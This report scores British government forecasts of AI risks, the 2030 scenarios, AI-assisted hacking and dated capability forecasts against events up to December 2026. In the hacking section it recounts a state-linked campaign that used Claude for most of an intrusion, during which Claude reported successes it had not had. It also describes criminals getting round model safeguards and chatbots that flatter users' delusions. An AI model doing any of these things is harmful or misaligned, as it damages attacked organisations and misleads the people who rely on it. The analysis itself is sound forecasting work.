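No known event contradicted the judgement about supply chains. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, but he used fireworks and camping fuel, which anyone can buy. No sophisticated chemical or biological attack carried out with AI's help is known from the period. The absence of attacks is only weak evidence that supply chains remained an obstacle, though, because such attacks were very rare before generative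 AI. An obstacle can also remain after one attacker gets past it, so it is hard to imagine what would have proved the analysts wrong.

In 2023 the British government wrote that better models would almost certainly come, but that it was "unclear" how far these would lead to significantly better applications by 2025. Nobody can score that forecast because it doesn't give a probability. The doubt was too strong about public use, since ChatGPT went from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. It was reasonable about business. Studies of particular tasks found productivity gains of up to 56%, but only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. The Government Office for Science still considered it uncertain whether the gains on single tasks would reach whole firms or the economy.

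### What a warning of surprises is worth

The analysts added that further threats would "almost certainly emerge that have not been anticipated". Judging by the security annex alone, they were right, because it does not mention chatbots that encourage a user's delusions, which became a public concern in 2025.

Some people in government had noticed that threat. In the discussion paper, the UK government mentioned that AI could nudge users towards harmful actions as an unintended result of its design. It also said that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, could promote radical views and lead to harmful behaviour. These descriptions are incomplete, but they are closer to what followed than anything in the four lists of malicious uses. So whether a threat was "unanticipated" for an official depends partly on which of the government's papers they had read.

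The warning is almost worthless as a forecast. It specifies no threat, date or scale, so nobody can design a test for it, and an analyst could repeat it every year and get an excellent Brier score.

The warning is more useful as advice on how to use the rest of the list. The analysts were telling ministers that the list would miss some harms. A department that believed them would keep some staff and money uncommitted, and would collect reports of incidents that fit none of its categories. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend much the same approach, which they call resilience. The analysts could have improved the warning with a number, such as an estimate of how many of the ten most serious AI harms of the next two years would be missing from their list. Somebody could then have checked the estimate, and ministers would have known whether to hold back a tenth of the budget or half of it.

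### Five scenarios for 2030

GO-Science also wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, with short versions in Annex A and full ones in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed. They and the organisers first identified 27 uncertainties and grouped them under five headings: what AI can do, who owns and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

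For each of the five headings, the organisers described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible worlds. They then compared every outcome with every other and removed the worlds whose parts didn't fit together, which left 13. The experts voted, and the final five were chosen because they were judged diverse and interesting enough, not because they were the most probable. The organisers also left out any largely benign future, so that departments would have problems to solve.

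The June 2026 edition also has five scenarios, most of them based on the first set. In the table, AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most mental tasks.

| First edition | The world in 2030 | In the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers build very capable agents, and accidents and attacks follow | Merged into Take-Off; Augmented Growth takes its place |
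| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Narrow systems automate many jobs, and the public turns against AI | Transformation Economy |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, some from authoritarian states, and a great deal of crime | Open Frontier |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A company launches an apparent AGI that nobody can fully test | Take-Off |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow, and investors move to fusion and quantum computing | Slow Burn |

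In its full 2024 report, the Government Office for Science imagined 15 events in 2025 that would have led to its scenarios. These can be checked against what happened. In "Wild West", authoritarian states begin to market capable AI services around the world at competitive prices, which fairly describes DeepSeek's arrival. In "Knife Edge", a breakthrough in architecture ends worries that scaling has reached its limits. Reasoning models had a similar effect, though the change was mainly in training rather than architecture.

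Other events went the opposite way from the scenarios. "AI Disappoints" includes an investment bust and a brief financial crisis, but outside funding for AI companies grew by more than 200% in 2025. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems, but in reality they kept improving general ones.

These misses don't count against the exercise, since the scenarios were alternatives. The exercise doesn't deserve full credit for DeepSeek either, because 15 events pointing in different directions were likely to include something that happened. A better test is whether a department that worked through "Wild West" in 2024 was readier for cheap Chinese models, but there is no public evidence either way. People outside government could use the short version in Annex A, which already described authoritarian states releasing some of the most advanced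 models. But GO-Science did not publish the full report, which was dated January 2024 and included the imagined events of 2025, until April 2025, three months after R1 came out.

### Why "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn"

At the low end of possible AI progress by 2030, the first edition described systems limited to "call and response", which answer a request and wait for the next one under human supervision. In the scenario "AI Disappoints", systems in 2030 still struggle with tasks that have several steps, and only a few organisations have managed to use partly autonomous agents.

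By early 2026, four years before the scenario's date, agents that could do 12 hours of programming had already passed that floor. The Government Office for Science renamed the scenario from "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn" in the new edition, published on 15 June 2026. It said AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities took longer, because companies could still find new ways to build existing models into products. "Slow Burn" therefore keeps the old scenario's weak economic effects and cautious adoption but assumes much more capable AI. The 32 members of the public who discussed the first set of scenarios in workshops had preferred "AI Disappoints" to the other futures.

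The new edition separates job losses from adoption, which makes six uncertainties, and scores each from 1 to 5. These scores are hard to compare with the previous edition's. A capability score of 1 now stands for systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026, so the lower score of "Open Frontier" (1, where its predecessor had 3) does not necessarily mean less capable AI.

### The lowest path and the autumn of 2026

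Two of the new scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", share the lowest of three capability paths. On this path, progress slows after 2028. By 2030, AI outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software engineering, and writes nearly all code. It also supports scientific advances, including drug discovery. But the Government Office for Science expects it to remain limited in producing novel insights, handling open-ended tasks and retaining skills it learns after release.

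Within six months of publication, AI had exceeded part of this description. Only the middle path names mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operations on infinite-dimensional spaces. Claude found a counterexample that no mathematician had found, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras. It is hard to deny that this is a novel insight.

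Programming is also close to the 2030 description, at least at Anthropic, if Claude writes over 90% of the company's code. The results in biology fit the path better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports laboratory evidence that designs from a general-purpose model, with help from specialised models, bound to all five of the targets tested. The path allows for this sort of support for drug discovery.

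The lowest path, in which AI beats people at only a minority of mental tasks in 2030, is still possible. Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI because computers can check many proofs. The Government Office for Science warned in June that gains in mathematics and coding might not carry over to work such as devising hypotheses or planning experiments. The autumn results don't settle whether they will, or show that AI can build a working relationship with a client, make a sensitive judgement about values or retain what it learns on the job.

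The lowest path was meant as a plausible minimum for 2030, but in mathematics it was already too low by December 2026, two years before its slowdown is due to begin. The first edition's minimum had also been too low. A department that uses the lowest path to test a policy, such as one on research funding, would be testing it against weaker AI than already exists.

The Department of Health and Social Care avoided this problem when it adapted the new scenarios. Its officials assumed high capability and used only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". They treated other matters as uncertain, such as access, security and how deeply the health service would adopt AI.

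## Forecasts of AI-assisted hacking

British officials published three forecasts of AI-assisted hacking between October 2023 and May 2025, all using the same probability yardstick. Events in 2025 and 2026 gave these forecasts a stricter test than most forecasts about AI receive.

### Three official forecasts

The earliest forecast is a single sentence in the 2023 security annex, in which the UK government judged that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" (a 25–35% chance). Its analysts expected AI to help attackers tailor phishing messages and replicate malware (harmful software). They considered experiments in finding software flaws much less mature, and thought criminals were less likely to succeed in creating new kinds of malware.

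The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps Britain defend its computers, returned to the subject in January 2024. In the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, analysts looked two years ahead and made four main judgements:

- AI would "almost certainly" (95–100%) increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks.
- The threat to 2025 would come from the "evolution and enhancement" of existing methods. The analysts gave no probability for this.
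- More sophisticated uses were "highly likely" (80–90%) to be restricted to attackers with good training data, expertise and money.
- More advanced uses were "unlikely" before 2025.

The analysts also estimated how much each type of attacker would gain at each stage of an attack. On their scale, plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift" and below "significant uplift".

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals, hackers for hire and activists |
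|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift |
| Making malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Moving through the victim's network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

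This forecast is more specific than anything in the four lists of malicious uses, because it identifies who will gain and at what stage. The highest grade, for novices who deceive people, fits what happened with phishing and cloned voices. But the grades are not quantified, and the row on tools is hard to reconcile with the text. In the text, the analysts say that any limited help with malware and software flaws will probably go only to attackers who are already capable, but in the table novices gain more than organised criminals. The novices' low starting point may explain part of the difference, but an assessor could still use the document to defend opposite verdicts on its accuracy.

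The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, judged it "highly likely" that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. It also judged it highly likely that more states and criminals would get AI-enabled tools. It rated fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". It added that "technical surprise is likely", which means 55–75% on the report's probability yardstick.

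### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it had detected in September. A group that the company linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes hindered the attackers by reporting successes it hadn't had.

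This was 90% automated, which is short of full automation, so the 2023 judgement was right. Its Brier score is 0.09, and including it with the annex's six other judgements raises their average from 0.02 to 0.03. An assessor who counted 90% as "fully" automated would score it 0.49. The forecast depended heavily on the word "fully", but the difference between 90% and full automation might not have mattered much to an official responsible for defending a ministry.

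The NCSC was right that a well-resourced state group would be among the first to use AI in this way, but its reasoning was less sound. In 2024 it thought that good training data would remain crucial, and that the most capable states might have enough malware to train an AI model. The group used a commercial product instead. The NCSC deserves some credit for also seeing a "realistic possibility" (40–50%) that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread.

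The campaign is also evidence against the lowest grades in the table. The NCSC expected that, before January 2026, AI would give even the most capable states only minimal help in moving through a victim's network, but Anthropic reported that Claude had carried out this step too.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, eleven months after the second NCSC assessment, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described this skill as a side effect of training the model to write code and reason better. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations.

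The May 2025 forecast had therefore identified the right ability almost a year ahead. Unlike the 2023 list of capabilities, it also ranked one development above all the others, so it would have been wrong if, say, automated deception had turned out to matter more. With a probability of 85%, its Brier score is 0.02.

The analysts were less successful in predicting where the ability would come from. The NCSC expected the biggest gains in finding unknown flaws to go to skilled attackers who could adapt models or build their own systems, but those gains came from a general-purpose model made by an American company. Scanning for military hacking programmes would probably not have revealed this, though a good forecast of how well AI would write software might have.

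Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, confirmed the advance. AISI sets models hacking tasks at several levels of difficulty. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. It also became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company's network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. By June, the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* was reporting that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had brought "a step-change in cyber capabilities".

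### The measured trend

AISI also measures how quickly models improve. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success. At a 50% chance, that length grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This implied a doubling time of about eight months, which AISI treated as an upper bound.

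The estimate didn't last long. In February 2026 AISI calculated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend as well, as the institute reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The difference between the two estimates compounds:

Growth over a period = 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

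Over two years, a doubling time of eight months gives eightfold growth, while one of 4.7 months gives about 34-fold growth. An official who used the first figure to plan two years ahead would have prepared for less than a quarter of the growth that the second implies.

Even extending the measured trends instead of relying on experts would probably have predicted Mythos Preview's result too late. As a rough calculation, if models could manage one-hour tasks in mid-2025, they needed about 4.3 doublings to reach 20-hour tasks, which would have taken until 2028 on the eight-month trend and until early 2027 on the faster one. In May 2026 AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, one of its network simulations, in six out of ten attempts. The comparison is imperfect because AISI excludes these simulations from the trend and lets models use far more computing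 on them.

Only six of the tasks behind the trend would take an expert eight hours or more, and people have timed few of those. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks can no longer measure how much better the newest models are. AISI says the fitted curve is not a prediction and doesn't show how models would perform against defended systems.

However, other researchers have found a similar acceleration. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten professional security experts. It found that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR's doubling time for software tasks in general is 4.2 months.

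### The hardest test

After Mythos Preview, AISI built harder simulations in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models did so without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt.

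The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had expected its hardest cybersecurity test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI sees models before their public release and had designed the test with the previous generation in mind, but the pace still surprised it.

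These results make it hard to score the NCSC's May 2025 judgement on fully automated attacks. The NCSC wrote that the "development" of such attacks was unlikely, which could mean that nobody would be able to carry one out or that nobody would do so. The judgement has been correct so far as a forecast of use, since no fully automated, advanced attack on a real organisation is publicly known. But by December 2026 it was in serious doubt as a forecast of capability.

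The forecast isn't clearly wrong even on the second reading. Thesis9 notes that OpenAI's models worked with their safeguards switched off, that no security team was watching for them, and that a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Tests by the firm Irregular, which use real software and hardware, show more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the "elite" category.

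### The autumn of 2026

The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks when he launched its annual review on 3 November 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were already fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit them at a matching rate.

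Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers running AI software designed for security testing on cheap open-weight models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. One of these tools was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI had already warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

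In May 2025 the NCSC had forecast something very similar. It thought skilled criminals were highly likely to get round the safeguards on existing AI models and commercial security-testing tools, and to sell the results as a service to less skilled criminals. The forecast was right about the attackers, the tools and the period, more than a year ahead.

The January 2024 judgement that AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks is much harder to assess. It covered the two years to January 2026, and the marked rise began about eight months later. AI-written phishing may well have increased attacks before then. The NCSC rated 89 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year, according to earlier editions of its annual review. Constantin reported 80 for the year to August 2026 in *NCSC annual review* (2026). These totals can't show whether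 AI increased attacks, because they don't count attacks that used AI separately and they depend on how the agency classifies incidents.

The NCSC wrote in its 2024 assessment that if attacks became more numerous, complex and damaging, this would indicate that attackers had managed to harness AI. Judged by the count of serious incidents, attackers would have gained this ability in 2025 and lost it in 2026, which is hardly plausible.

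### Marking the judgements

| Judgement | Direction | Size | Attacker | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: AI fully automates hacking by 2025 (unlikely) | Right | Right, though AI did most of one campaign | None named | Right |
| 2024: more attacks, with more impact, within two years (almost certain) | Right | No figure given | Broadly right | Unproven; the clear rise came eight months late |
| 2024: more advanced uses before 2025 (unlikely) | Right | No figure given | Right about states, wrong about what they needed | Right |
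| 2024: little or no help in moving through networks by January 2026 (no probability) | Wrong | Too low | Wrong about capable states | Wrong |
| 2025: finding and exploiting flaws is the main development by 2027 (highly likely) | Right | No figure given | Partly right | Right |
| 2025: more attackers get AI tools by 2027 (highly likely) | Right | No figure given | Right | Right |
| 2025: fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 (unlikely) | Right for use, doubtful for capability | Too low for capability | Too early to say | Open |

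Analysts nearly always predicted the direction of change correctly but rarely estimated its size. This omission matters more in hacking than in most fields. By 2025, analysts agreed that AI would help people find software flaws, but a software company also needs to know how many more reports to expect. It could handle twice as many by hiring a few more engineers, but fifty times as many would require it to change how it works.

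### Faster and cheaper, but not new

The NCSC has a good defence of its record. It said in both assessments that AI would improve existing methods, not create new kinds of attack. Martin reports that in November 2026 it said attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, and that the tools offered typical attackers nothing they couldn't already obtain. The tools were simply quicker, more thorough and cheap to run, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. According to Constantin, 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts.

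In 2024 the NCSC correctly warned that AI was highly likely to shorten the time organisations had to install security updates before attackers struck. The warning was also useful, because a hospital or council that acted on it would have closed many of the weaknesses that attackers used in 2026.

Critics can reply that the more important change was in finding previously unknown flaws, and that it came sooner than the forecasts suggested. In January 2024 the NCSC wrote that this work would continue to rely on human expertise "in the near term". If that meant the two years covered by the assessment, the period ended about three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The judgement was correct for that period, but a reader could easily have concluded that the danger was many years away. In December 2026 the NCSC itself described the latest advance in a publication titled *A major step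 change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

The 2024 analysts also qualified their forecast by assuming that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", such as artificial general intelligence, during the period. They said such a breakthrough could have serious implications for malware and for "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed. The effect they warned of then came from ordinary improvements in coding and reasoning. Stating the assumption was honest, but an estimate of how likely it was to fail would have been more useful to ministers.

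The NCSC's defence is about how attackers use AI, while the objection is about what AI can do, so the two sides are partly arguing about different things. The agency's record on use is strong. But its evidence that attacks aren't novel is weaker than its evidence that they have increased, because it only knows about attacks that somebody notices. A spy quietly exploiting an unknown flaw is the attacker least likely to be noticed. Martin reports that the tools of autumn 2026 are noisy and easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that later ones may not be.

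Restricted access may also be a major reason for the absence of novel attacks. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to chosen organisations, while many of the autumn's attackers relied on cheap open-weight models. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed frontier models by four months in hacking performance, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

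More accurate forecast dates might not have changed what the government did. In May 2025, the NCSC named flaw-finding as the main danger. A £70 million centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in Britain's infrastructure appeared in the government's plans in November 2026. That was eighteen months after the warning and seven months after Mythos Preview. This supports Bengio and colleagues' view that experts can name a danger in time but that governments respond late. But it is only one case, and the government had begun using AI to search its own networks before November 2026.

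### Forecasts to 2028

The NCSC has since published a third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. The NCSC's annual review says it is "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, locking up systems until the operator pays. It also says it is "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states will by then "routinely use AI cyber" for political ends.

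At least one forecast for 2028 already looks late. In June 2026 the agency thought attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in ageing technology at scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a report by the defence think tank RUSI. Within about five months, attackers were doing something close to this across several sectors.

The agency is also divided, or at least cautious, about who will benefit. Its annual review says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own and can change the systems under attack. David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that AI is likely to help attackers more in the short term. Both could be right if defenders take a few years to catch up, but neither statement gives a timescale.

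## Whether dated forecasts of AI capability come too early or too late

The British assessments of hacking were usually right about the direction of change, but they gave few dates and almost no quantities. Since 2016, other people have forecast AI progress in years, test scores and percentages. The dates for many of those forecasts have now passed, so we can check whether they err in one direction consistently enough for officials to correct for it.

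### What AI researchers expected

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in May and June 2016. The team had invited everyone with a paper at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 21% replied. The survey covered 32 milestones, and between 24 and 52 people gave dates for each. Grace and her colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the date when the average showed a 50% chance of the milestone being reached.

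These six milestones are clear enough to check. As in Mullins's study, a negative error means that the ability arrived ahead of its forecast date:

| Milestone | 50% date | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | The program Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 | Under −1 year |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | No robot could by then | Positive |
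| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could in 2021 | About −3 years |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Late 2024 | No robot could by then | Positive |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | Early 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could in 2022–2023 | About −3 years |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | A DeepSeek model beat the top human score in 2025 | About −24 years |

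The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best student scored 90. Researchers had thought it would take six times as long to develop AI that could do this as AI that could fold laundry.

Survey respondents estimated when a milestone would become feasible, not when somebody would reach it. The later version of the survey defines "feasible" as meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach the milestone within a year if it chose to. On that definition, one could defend the laundry forecast by arguing that no rich laboratory had tried hard enough. It also makes the essay and programming forecasts look worse, because both abilities must have been feasible some time before a company demonstrated them.

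In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,778 researchers and 39 tasks (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About 250 people gave estimates for each task. Respondents saw at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments, from scratch and without help. By early 2026, agents were finishing 12-hour programming tasks about half the time, so that forecast was probably a year or two too late.

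Their answers also depended on the form of the question. Half the respondents named the year by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the survey team gave them equal weight. Different wording could easily have moved a published date from such a survey by many years.

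The combined date for that milestone moved only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved to 2047 in the following year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Such surveys may in large part measure how impressed researchers are by the latest models.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem

One task in the 2023 survey was to solve a problem from a list of long-standing unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". Researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do this within 27 years, by about 2050.

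On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs the next day, and it passed.

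This was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but Alpöge was working with the model, so it isn't the best test of the forecast. An earlier result fits the forecast's wording better. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to another Millennium problem, which OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits to an internal system. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

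According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had set the model to work a week earlier on all six remaining Millennium problems, which is very nearly the task in the survey. Up to 10,000 copies worked for about 88 hours. However, Alpöge and another mathematician had spent almost a year on closely related problems using OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see this work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's sessions had improved its models. Even so, the model completed the task about 24 years before the forecast date.

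A 50% date of 2050 leaves some probability for 2026, so this one result doesn't prove the researchers wrong. But people who forecast much closer to the event did no better. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, about the Millennium problems. Williams reports that they gave a 10% chance that another of the problems would be solved by the end of 2026, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.81. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's own researchers hadn't expected their model to solve any of the six Millennium problems then unsolved.

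### Contests on test scores

Test scores are easier to mark than milestones, because somebody publishes a number. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest in which practised forecasters predicted the best score that any AI would achieve on four tests by the middle of 2022 and in later years. These were the first year's results:

| Test | Forecast | Result |
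|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had also given ranges they thought 90% likely to contain the answer, and the results for mathematics and exam questions fell outside those ranges. The best mathematics score was 6.9% when they started. They expected it to nearly double, but it rose sevenfold. Steinhardt said he would have predicted even less progress. Progress was slower than expected only on the altered pictures.

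In a larger contest, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts argued in teams about threats to humanity between June and October 2022. Most of its questions look decades ahead, but some have come due. AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Both groups also underestimated the scores that models would reach by mid-2025 on MATH, MMLU and a test of reading long passages, though the experts were less wrong.

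This tournament began around when Google announced the 50% score on MATH, so its participants could have learned from the surprise in Steinhardt's contest. They were still too cautious about AI, but the same people expected too much from some climate technologies, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

### The AI Digest survey

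In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited 421 entrants through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results. Of the entrants, 73% had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that could outperform people at every task by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in the 2023 survey did.

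| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

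These forecasts were much better than those of Steinhardt's contestants. Two were almost exact, and one was too high. The entrants also had some luck with the timing. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Anyone who answered after that had to forecast a much smaller rise.

The forecasts were furthest off on hacking. Epoch AI found two likely causes in the explanations that a few dozen entrants gave for their answers. Some entrants didn't extend the existing trend because they thought the test looked hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do.

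Entrants who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts for the tests than those who expected it later, but were no more accurate overall.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings, which run from low to critical. The median entrant gave a 60% chance that the hacking rating would go from low to medium, a 65% chance that the rating for the model's ability to act on its own would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would go from medium to high. All three increases happened. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge the entrants' accuracy. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

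The entrants' worst numerical error was in forecasting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of 16 billion dollars by the end of 2025, but the figure was 30.4 billion. The survey had included an outdated starting figure of 4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculated that even an entrant who expected revenue to triple from the correct figure, about 6.4 billion, would have forecast only 19.2 billion. By contrast, the entrants overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and about 0.6% did.

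### A virology test that models had already passed

Forecasters made a more alarming error about biology than about hacking. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about AI and man-made epidemics. One question was when an AI model would do as well as a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. Most thought it would be after 2030.

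SecureBio, the research organisation behind the test, then tried it on OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, and the model matched the top team. It scored about 44% and beat 94% of the individual virologists, who had averaged about 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. The experts' forecasts, made only a few months earlier, were therefore wrong by at least five years.

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April. The ability may well have existed inside the company while the experts were answering. If so, they were wrong about what AI could already do, and nobody outside OpenAI could easily have corrected them.

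The median expert also put the annual chance of a man-made epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Safeguards on models and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA lowered the estimate to about 0.4%. Nobody can score these estimates, because an event with a 1.5% annual chance will usually not happen for decades, whether the estimate is right or five times too high. But the experts had in effect named a condition for stronger precautions, believed it was years away, and then learned that it had already been met.

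The AI Digest's entrants made a related mistake with OpenAI's biological rating. According to Epoch AI, many argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly new kind of threat, which still seems correct. But OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered models that gave meaningful help to someone with basic training in biology, and the entrants underestimated this more ordinary ability.

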